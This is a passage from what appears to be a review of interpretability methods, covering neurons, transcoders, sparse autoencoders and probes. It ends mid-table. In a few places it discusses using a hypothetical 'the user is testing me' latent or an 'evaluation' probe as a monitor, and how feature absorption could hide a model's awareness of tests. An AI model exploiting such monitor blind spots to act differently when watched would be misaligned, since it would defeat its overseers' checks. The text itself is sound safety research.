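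By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This figure is hard to compare with older ones because the older definition counts a neuron as polysemantic even if it contributes the unrelated concepts on separate occasions. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

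Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active units from a large dictionary. Many of the learned units were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions, even though researchers use transcoders to avoid working with neurons. In the later layers of most of the models, these copies accounted for over half of all unit activations. They also made up most of the units that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

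This is some evidence for using neurons as the basis, because the training objective did not refer to neurons and could have produced other directions. However, only a minority of the units in each dictionary are copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses what the other units represent.

### What changed: the models, the tools or the definition

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, and the researchers used different tools and counted different things, so comparing the figures doesn't show that neurons have become much easier to understand. For each of these differences, at least one case shows its effect while most other things stayed the same.

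The models did change. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 was the same size as the original and trained on the same data, so its architecture accounts for much of the improvement in its last layer. Cammarata says that weak tools had also made the old layers look worse than they were. Arora and colleagues suggest that language models have changed in a similar way. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their neurons on each token by design, and the gated neurons in most recent models may let them hold more features without using more neurons at once.

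A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. One acts as a gate after passing through a function similar to ReLU, and the other determines the sign of the output. Suppose the gate uses the input's first coordinate and the other value is the second coordinate. The input (3, 3) then gives an output of about 8.6, and (3, −3) gives about −8.6. These inputs are perpendicular, so they can be as unrelated as any two inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that real gated neurons behave much like this when strongly active. This mechanism gives Cammarata a reason to count the positive and negative poles separately, but a researcher who counts whole neurons would find many neurons with two jobs where Cammarata finds one job per pole.

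The method used to estimate each unit's effect changed the comparison between neurons and SAE latents, even though the model, task and neurons stayed the same. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, a standard method, they needed somewhat more neurons than SAE latents to account for the model's choice of verb. When they switched to a method called RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. With integrated gradients alone, they would have reported that SAEs offer a more compact description.

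The two readings of the "John" neuron differ only in how they define a concept. Shone and Dunlap can accept everything in the older description of the neuron's inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that such cases are common. A neuron may respond only to the word "bank" yet look polysemantic because it is active for both a lender and a riverside.

One study measured how similar neuron activity was between sentences that shared a word but not a meaning, and between sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity was more similar when the sentences shared a word. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. For neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared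 a word.

That 57% applies only to a dataset of words with several meanings, so it doesn't justify dismissing half of all reported polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score in GPT-2, they reclassified only about 10% of the flagged neurons per layer on average, though they call their correction conservative. Word forms therefore explain some of the older results, but probably not most.

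None of these comparisons shows how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from each change. Researchers could find out by applying the 2023 scoring methods to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 audit to the models from 2023. If the old methods also rated most of Qwen3-32B's neurons as interpretable, most of the rise would come from the change in models. If the new audit rated the 2023 models' neurons as interpretable, those neurons would have been interpretable already, and the old methods would have underrated them.

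### Which disagreements a measurement could settle

Researchers who measure how many neurons a model needs still have to choose what to report. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026), a response to Tigges and colleagues, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept only the most active neurons on each token and recorded how many each model needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

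In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The share also fell and the number also rose in the three other families of dense models (those without experts). A researcher interested in how selective neurons are will see larger models getting cleaner, while one who has to read all the neurons involved in a prediction will see the task getting harder. Both readings fit the measurements. The title of the reply overstates what the measurements show, because a model can use many neurons that each have a clear function.

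The study also found that the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on which neurons the researcher includes. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and all the neurons in a shared expert, which is active on every token. Counting both, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

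In two other mixture-of-experts models, the expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends less on token identity.

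Weak activations are a more serious problem for the neuron view, and measurement can address it. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier attempt to build models with cleaner neurons, using an activation function designed to discourage superposition. The function hurt performance until the researchers added a normalisation step, and they later suspected that this step had reintroduced superposition through the smaller activations. Neurons could therefore look clean when strongly active and still store other information in their weak activity.

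Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for this worry. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder units on an automated test of interpretability when the test used only their strongest activations. When the test sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder units' did. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues suggests that the weak activations matter little for the model's predictions on average, but they could still matter a great deal on rare inputs.

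testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same concern about the choice of texts. Researchers want interpretability to warn them of behaviour they haven't seen before, so a description that works on ordinary documents may fail where they most need it. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. These are experiments that the neuron view could fail.

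Researchers can also look for concepts that no single neuron captures. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases on a transcoder and on the neurons of the layer it imitated. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder unit contained the phrase. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although it reached 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. They also examined one layer of Gemma 3 4B on the task of translating the Russian word for "red". In that layer, the model used three polysemantic neurons and no dedicated "red" neuron, while the transcoder had units for "red" that each combined two to four neurons.

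These cases show that other directions can match human concepts better, but not that the model uses those directions as units. Nor can we tell whether it does from how well a dictionary imitates the layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's training from the neurons' directions, it reached the same loss as a standard transcoder, and faster. But 92% of its units resembled a neuron on the input side, compared with 11% in the standard one. Two dictionaries can therefore do about equally well on the training objective while dividing up the layer very differently.

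The choice of score can reverse the ranking of transcoders and neurons. Transcoders reproduced a layer's output more accurately than a small set of active neurons did. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction to the neurons' output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. A researcher who wants to explain the model's behaviour has reason to prefer the score based on predictions, since some of what the transcoder reconstructs evidently has little effect on that behaviour.

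inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%. It could show whether independent raters reach a similar figure on the same neurons, provided that they fix in advance how weak an activation they will consider and when two uses count as one. It can't show that their rule is the correct one. No further data about the "John" neuron would settle whether a hacking tool and an evangelist belong to one concept. Researchers can still agree on the narrower statement that the neuron makes "John" more likely in both contexts, and this is enough to predict what will happen if they switch it off.

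Researchers can also compare bases by how well they work in practice. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So even for one model, the best basis may depend on whether a researcher wants to build a detector or change the model's behaviour.

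The right basis may also differ between parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and because the residual stream needs compression much more. If Linsefors is right, the 2026 findings about neurons do not carry over to most probes and steering vectors, which use directions in the residual stream. A researcher who finds a direction there for "the user is testing me" cannot point to an activation function that singles it out, so she needs other evidence that the model uses it.

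## Dictionary size, sparsity and random seed

No activation function singles out particular directions in the residual stream, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to choose them. Training selects directions that score well on the SAE's objective. The resulting dictionary therefore depends on that objective and the researcher's settings, as well as on the model.

### What the training objective assumes

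An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list of latent strengths *f*, and a decoder, which turns those strengths into an approximation *x̂* of the activation:

*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *d*

Training sets the matrices *W* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *d*. The function σ is often ReLU. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction. A standard SAE minimises the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

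The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. *S*(*f*) is a sparsity penalty, for example the sum of the latent strengths, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps only the *k* strongest latents.

The decoder assumes that features are linear, and the encoder assumes that one weighted sum and a cut-off are enough to tell whether a feature is present. The sparsity penalty assumes that features are sparse and that the sparser of two equally accurate descriptions is better. The reconstruction error treats the largest parts of an activation as the most important, regardless of how the model uses them.

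That last assumption can produce latents that don't correspond to any unit the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

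Both descriptions are exact, so only the penalty distinguishes them. If *S* counts active latents, the penalty for the blue square is 2λ with six latents and λ with nine. If *S* adds up their strengths, and "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, the penalties are 2λ and √2λ (about 1.41λ). Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent whenever the dictionary is large enough to include one, even if the network computes colour and shape separately. If a researcher then reported that the network has a concept of blue squares, her finding would be an effect of her dictionary size.

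### Larger dictionaries

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They used eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" introduced a method called stitching, which compares SAEs of two sizes by inserting latents from the larger one into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the combined SAE was counting it twice. The paper called these reconstruction latents and found that they could be swapped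 for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as novel if its best match in the smaller SAE scored below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts scored about 0.3. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. The error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14, so there is no sign of a size at which nothing is missing.

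Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To break such latents down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their larger SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

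In a test of these decompositions, a language model was given descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent and had to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

This is good evidence against treating the larger SAE's latents as indivisible. It is weaker evidence that "German" and "scientist" are the model's own units, because a meta-SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions. Its latents also explained only 55% of the variance in the larger SAE's latent directions. The model might even use both levels, if one part retrieves facts about Einstein and another uses only the German component. An SAE cannot show both levels at full strength, because their sum would reconstruct the same activation twice.

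According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), an SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts has to omit or merge concepts, and one with more has to leave latents unused or duplicate them. But the number of concepts depends on how finely a researcher chooses to divide them. Leask and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

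### Splitting and absorption

When a researcher enlarges a dictionary, one broad latent often becomes several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a larger SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces, and some tasks call for the finer division.

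The same paper describes a more serious problem, feature absorption. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A separate latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for "starts with S".

Sparsity training rewards an SAE for using fewer active latents, which can keep a general latent from activating on inputs it should cover. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S, so an accurate SAE would need two active latents. If the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, it needs only that latent and can leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive.

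Chanin and colleagues checked that the model's spelling depended on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. Switching off this latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

They also reproduced absorption with four invented features, which had mutually perpendicular directions, and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE failed to recover the features even though the data met its stated assumptions, since every feature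 was a direction and the dictionary had the right size.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it became more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which responds to 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who reads only the inputs that activate the latent most strongly will not see the words it misses.

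Absorption could affect the invented latent 8,102, which the researcher labelled "the user is testing me". Suppose the dictionary also contains a latent for programming tests. Every programming test is a test, so that latent could absorb the more general 8,102, which would then not activate on those prompts. If she used 8,102 as a monitor, she might conclude that the model never notices programming tests.

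### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. Nobody chooses a seed for theoretical reasons, so ideally it would not affect the findings.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

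Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Even across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, whereas one would expect overlap to grow with size if large dictionaries were converging on a complete list of features.

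Some of the latents that failed to recur were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with about 87% accuracy which passages activated it. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. A researcher who used only the other seed would probably have missed the citation latent.

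Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how much the unshared latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and estimated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

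In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, a feature's average chance of reappearing in another run was about 75%, which is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a far smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. The gap therefore doesn't show that either result is wrong.

Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off groups of latents. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. The latents' automatic descriptions also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%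 respectively.

A small average effect could hide a large one on rare inputs, as with neurons' weak activations. But these results suggest that dictionaries trained with different seeds differ mostly in details that contribute little to ordinary predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the space spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated the corresponding space in other runs well. A plane is a simple example of such a space. If several features lie in one plane, two SAEs can both devote latents to it but choose different directions within it, much as a researcher can rotate a pair of axes by 45 degrees without losing information. The plane then recurs across seeds even though no single latent does.

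They demonstrated this mechanism with 100 invented features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features had directions spread through the whole space, and SAEs with different seeds recovered these almost perfectly. The other twenty lay in a single plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises the same way.

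The sparsity mechanism changes the amount of agreement too. These are the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for several SAEs with the same dictionary size on the same layer:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
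| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE has the highest agreement across seeds but reconstructs the activations least well. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but reduces agreement. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper drop in agreement on the small model Pythia-70m. Across three seeds, 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

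### What each architecture can detect

Researchers often choose between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each design also presupposes a certain arrangement of concepts and misses concepts arranged differently.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents temperature along a line from cold through mild to hot, a latent can be active for everything above some point or everything below it, so it can isolate "hot" or "cold" but not "mild". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general condition for ReLU SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. One latent can separate a concept exactly only if the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all examples of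 the concept doesn't meet the smallest such region that contains everything else.

If one latent responds to everything above freezing and another to everything below 25 °C, a researcher can isolate "mild" by looking for inputs that activate both. But no group of latents that must all be active can isolate "extreme temperatures", however large the dictionary, because any range they pick out that includes both cold and hot also includes everything in between.

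A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, so the regions where latents activate can have more varied shapes. Hindupur and colleagues show that a TopK SAE assumes concepts differ in angle and that every concept needs the same number of latents.

They tested these predictions on artificial data. In a two-dimensional example, some clusters of points lay close to the origin, and no straight line could separate one of these clusters from the others. They used F1 to score how well a latent picked out a cluster, where 1 means that it picked out every point in the cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never more than 0.5 on the one that no line could.

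In another experiment, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when *k* was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

The paper also introduces an SAE called SpaDE, which compares an activation with learned reference points and activates the latents whose points are closest. It scored 1 on both clusters. But SpaDE relies on concepts being far apart in Euclidean distance, and the researchers warn that it can divide them too finely. They built the artificial data to break the older designs' assumptions, so the results show how those designs can fail but not how often they do. They found similar but less clear differences in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and in DINOv2, an image model. In DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents matched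 the image classes more closely than the other SAEs' did.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

The temperature example assumed a straight line, but real models often seem to represent such scales as curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a date, an age, a colour or a temperature. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. They call such curves and surfaces manifolds.

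Because the prompts varied one concept at a time, the plots were likely to show differences in that concept, but this did not guarantee that neighbouring values would appear next to each other, as they did. The researchers also moved activations step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly. This is better evidence than the plots that the model uses the arrangement.

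An SAE can represent a loop in more than one way. If the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reach any point of that plane, with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "capture" for cases like this, where a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole shape. The SAE could instead have seven latents, one for each day, with one active at a time, which they call "shattering". Here too, the sparsity penalty favours the larger number of more specific latents.

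Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found that, on average, they spread each shape in the model's representations over more latents than its dimensions required, with the latents overlapping. The paper calls this dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who examined one of these latents alone could describe it accurately and still not realise that the model represents time as a continuous curve.

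This could also explain why seeds disagree. There are many ways to cut a loop into segments, and if they reconstruct the activations about equally well, the starting weights may determine which one an SAE finds. The curved shape also affects attempts to control the model, because adding one latent's direction moves an activation in a straight line and can take it off the curve.

Researchers can sometimes identify which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that are active together more or less often than their individual activation rates would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work as well. They consider their co-activation method an unreliable workaround because many latents respond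 to a mixture of things.

Their work replaces one assumption about features with another. They acknowledge that "manifold" is partly a convention and that real activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition. Still, an SAE could have captured the shapes compactly, but the results show that theirs did not.

### Does recurrence show that a feature is real?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check" for SAE findings. The check has some support, because stable latents contribute most to the model's predictions and largely disappear when researchers train the SAEs on an untrained GPT-2.

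Recurrence also seems to be more than an effect of loose matching. Lim and colleagues had expected latents whose directions lay close to many others in the same dictionary to be less likely to recur, but found they were more likely to. This could be because a latent in a crowded region will have some match above the 0.7 threshold in any other dictionary, even if the two respond to different tokens. To check, they compared when the matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best matches and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so most matched latents did respond to the same tokens.

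But SAEs can agree because of choices researchers made in initialising or training them. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another team could match latents between neighbouring layers so well. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that restarting inactive latents briefly made dictionaries from different seeds look very similar early in training, but their similarity then fell below that of dictionaries trained without restarts. An SAE can also look fully trained long before its latents have settled. In the same small network, reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

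Researchers can also design SAEs so that different training runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, traced instability to specific properties of SAEs and made small changes to a TopK SAE that improved its stability and reconstruction. Greater stability makes results easier to repeat, but if the assumptions that single out one dictionary are wrong, every run will arrive at the same wrong dictionary.

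A latent can be stable across seeds and still mislead, as the blue square example shows. The sparsity penalty is the same whatever the seed, so SAEs with nine latents could all learn a "blue square" latent from a network that only uses colour and shape separately. Likewise, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, although nothing in the model corresponds to the exception for "short".

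A real feature can fail to recur. The twenty invented features that shared a plane were real by construction, yet they reappeared only a quarter of the time. A researcher who kept only stable latents would have discarded most of them. She would have done better to check whether the plane recurred, though she would have learned less about the features in it.

Some findings may hold up better because they don't depend on particular latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physical equations and found a mean similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different SAE seeds. But when the researchers retrained the networks themselves, a measure of the localisation of causal effects remained stable.

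If latent 8,102 reappears under twenty seeds, the researcher can rule out the starting weights as its cause, but not the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size or the architecture, which all twenty runs shared. To test those, she has to vary them one at a time or use a method without them. Her linear probe has no sparsity penalty or dictionary, so she would learn more from it than from a twenty-first seed. But she trained the probe on the same sorted prompts that she used to pick out latent 8,102, so a flaw in those prompts could make the probe and the latent agree.

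## Probe class and the property the probe is asked to find

A researcher who trains a probe instead of an SAE still has to choose a probe class and decide in advance what property to look for, and either choice can change what she finds.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

For a property with two values, such as "test" and "not a test", a linear probe computes

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is a direction, *b* shifts the cut-off point, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the researcher's labels. A small nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

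*p*(*x*) = σ(*v* · ReLU(*Ux* + *c*) + *b*)

Training now also sets the matrix *U* and the vectors *c* and *v*.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and the researcher wants to know whether they are equal. The four activations are the corners of a square, with the two "equal" cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates those two corners from the others, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can classify all four correctly, because ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂) is 2 when the coordinates are equal and 0 when they differ.

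It is unclear whether a model represents equality when it stores two numbers and a nonlinear probe compares them. A researcher who used only linear probes would miss information that the activations contain, while one who used a nonlinear probe might credit the model with a comparison that her probe made. The second error becomes more likely as the probe gets larger. With enough hidden units and training data, a probe could compute the property from activations that merely preserve the input text.

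### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

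The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so much of its accuracy on the real task could have come from memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

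Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer represented grammar no better. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

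The researcher with the "test" probe could use the same check. Suppose she wrote her prompts from twenty templates. She gives each template a random label, A or B, and trains a second linear probe to predict it. Her original probe sorted 93 of 100 new prompts correctly. If the second probe gets 90 right, the selectivity is 3 points, and the original may only have learned to recognise her templates. That explanation is much less likely if the second probe gets 55 right, which gives a selectivity of 38 points.

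A researcher has to think of the templates before she can control for them, because a control task only covers the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve a task when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

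*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. The random labels used to measure selectivity can expose memorisation, but not a second property that happens to accompany the target. Devbunova's "evaluation" probe detected benchmark format, which a probe can do without memorising anything, so it could be highly selective and still be misnamed.

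### Should a probe extract everything it can?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information an activation *R* carries about a property *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before the activation is known, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction error, also in bits, can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*) but can be higher. A poor probe therefore makes the activation look less informative than it is, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. For English parts of speech, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits. The best probe on the language model BERT had an average error of 0.23 bits, so the activations supplied an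 estimated 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations contain the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though people who know a language have memorised much of it.

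But their own argument implies that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, however good or bad the model is. A computation can't add information that the sentence didn't already contain, and none is lost because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. Finding this information in the activations is guaranteed, so by Woodward's criterion it can't count as evidence about the model.

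Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted. They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT supplied more information in only five of eleven languages. In some of the others, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain cannot be negative in theory, so these estimates show how far a probe trained on limited data can fall short of the ideal probe.

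Researchers have not agreed on a measure of ease. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits due to the probe's own complexity. Selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that queries a model through a prompt and found that it scored 74.5% on random tags, making it the least selective of the probes compared. Other tests in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

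### The Othello board

The board game Othello provided an unusually clear test of how much the choice of probe matters, because researchers could calculate the correct board state for every activation. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only the sequence of squares played and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

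To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong about 20.4% of the time. About 47% of squares were occupied, so this is close to the error of about 23.5% expected from identifying every empty square and guessing the colours of the rest. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, and they failed on an untrained network, so they were not simply computing the board themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

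Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) revised this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same trained model but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly.

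| Labels for each square | Probe class | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
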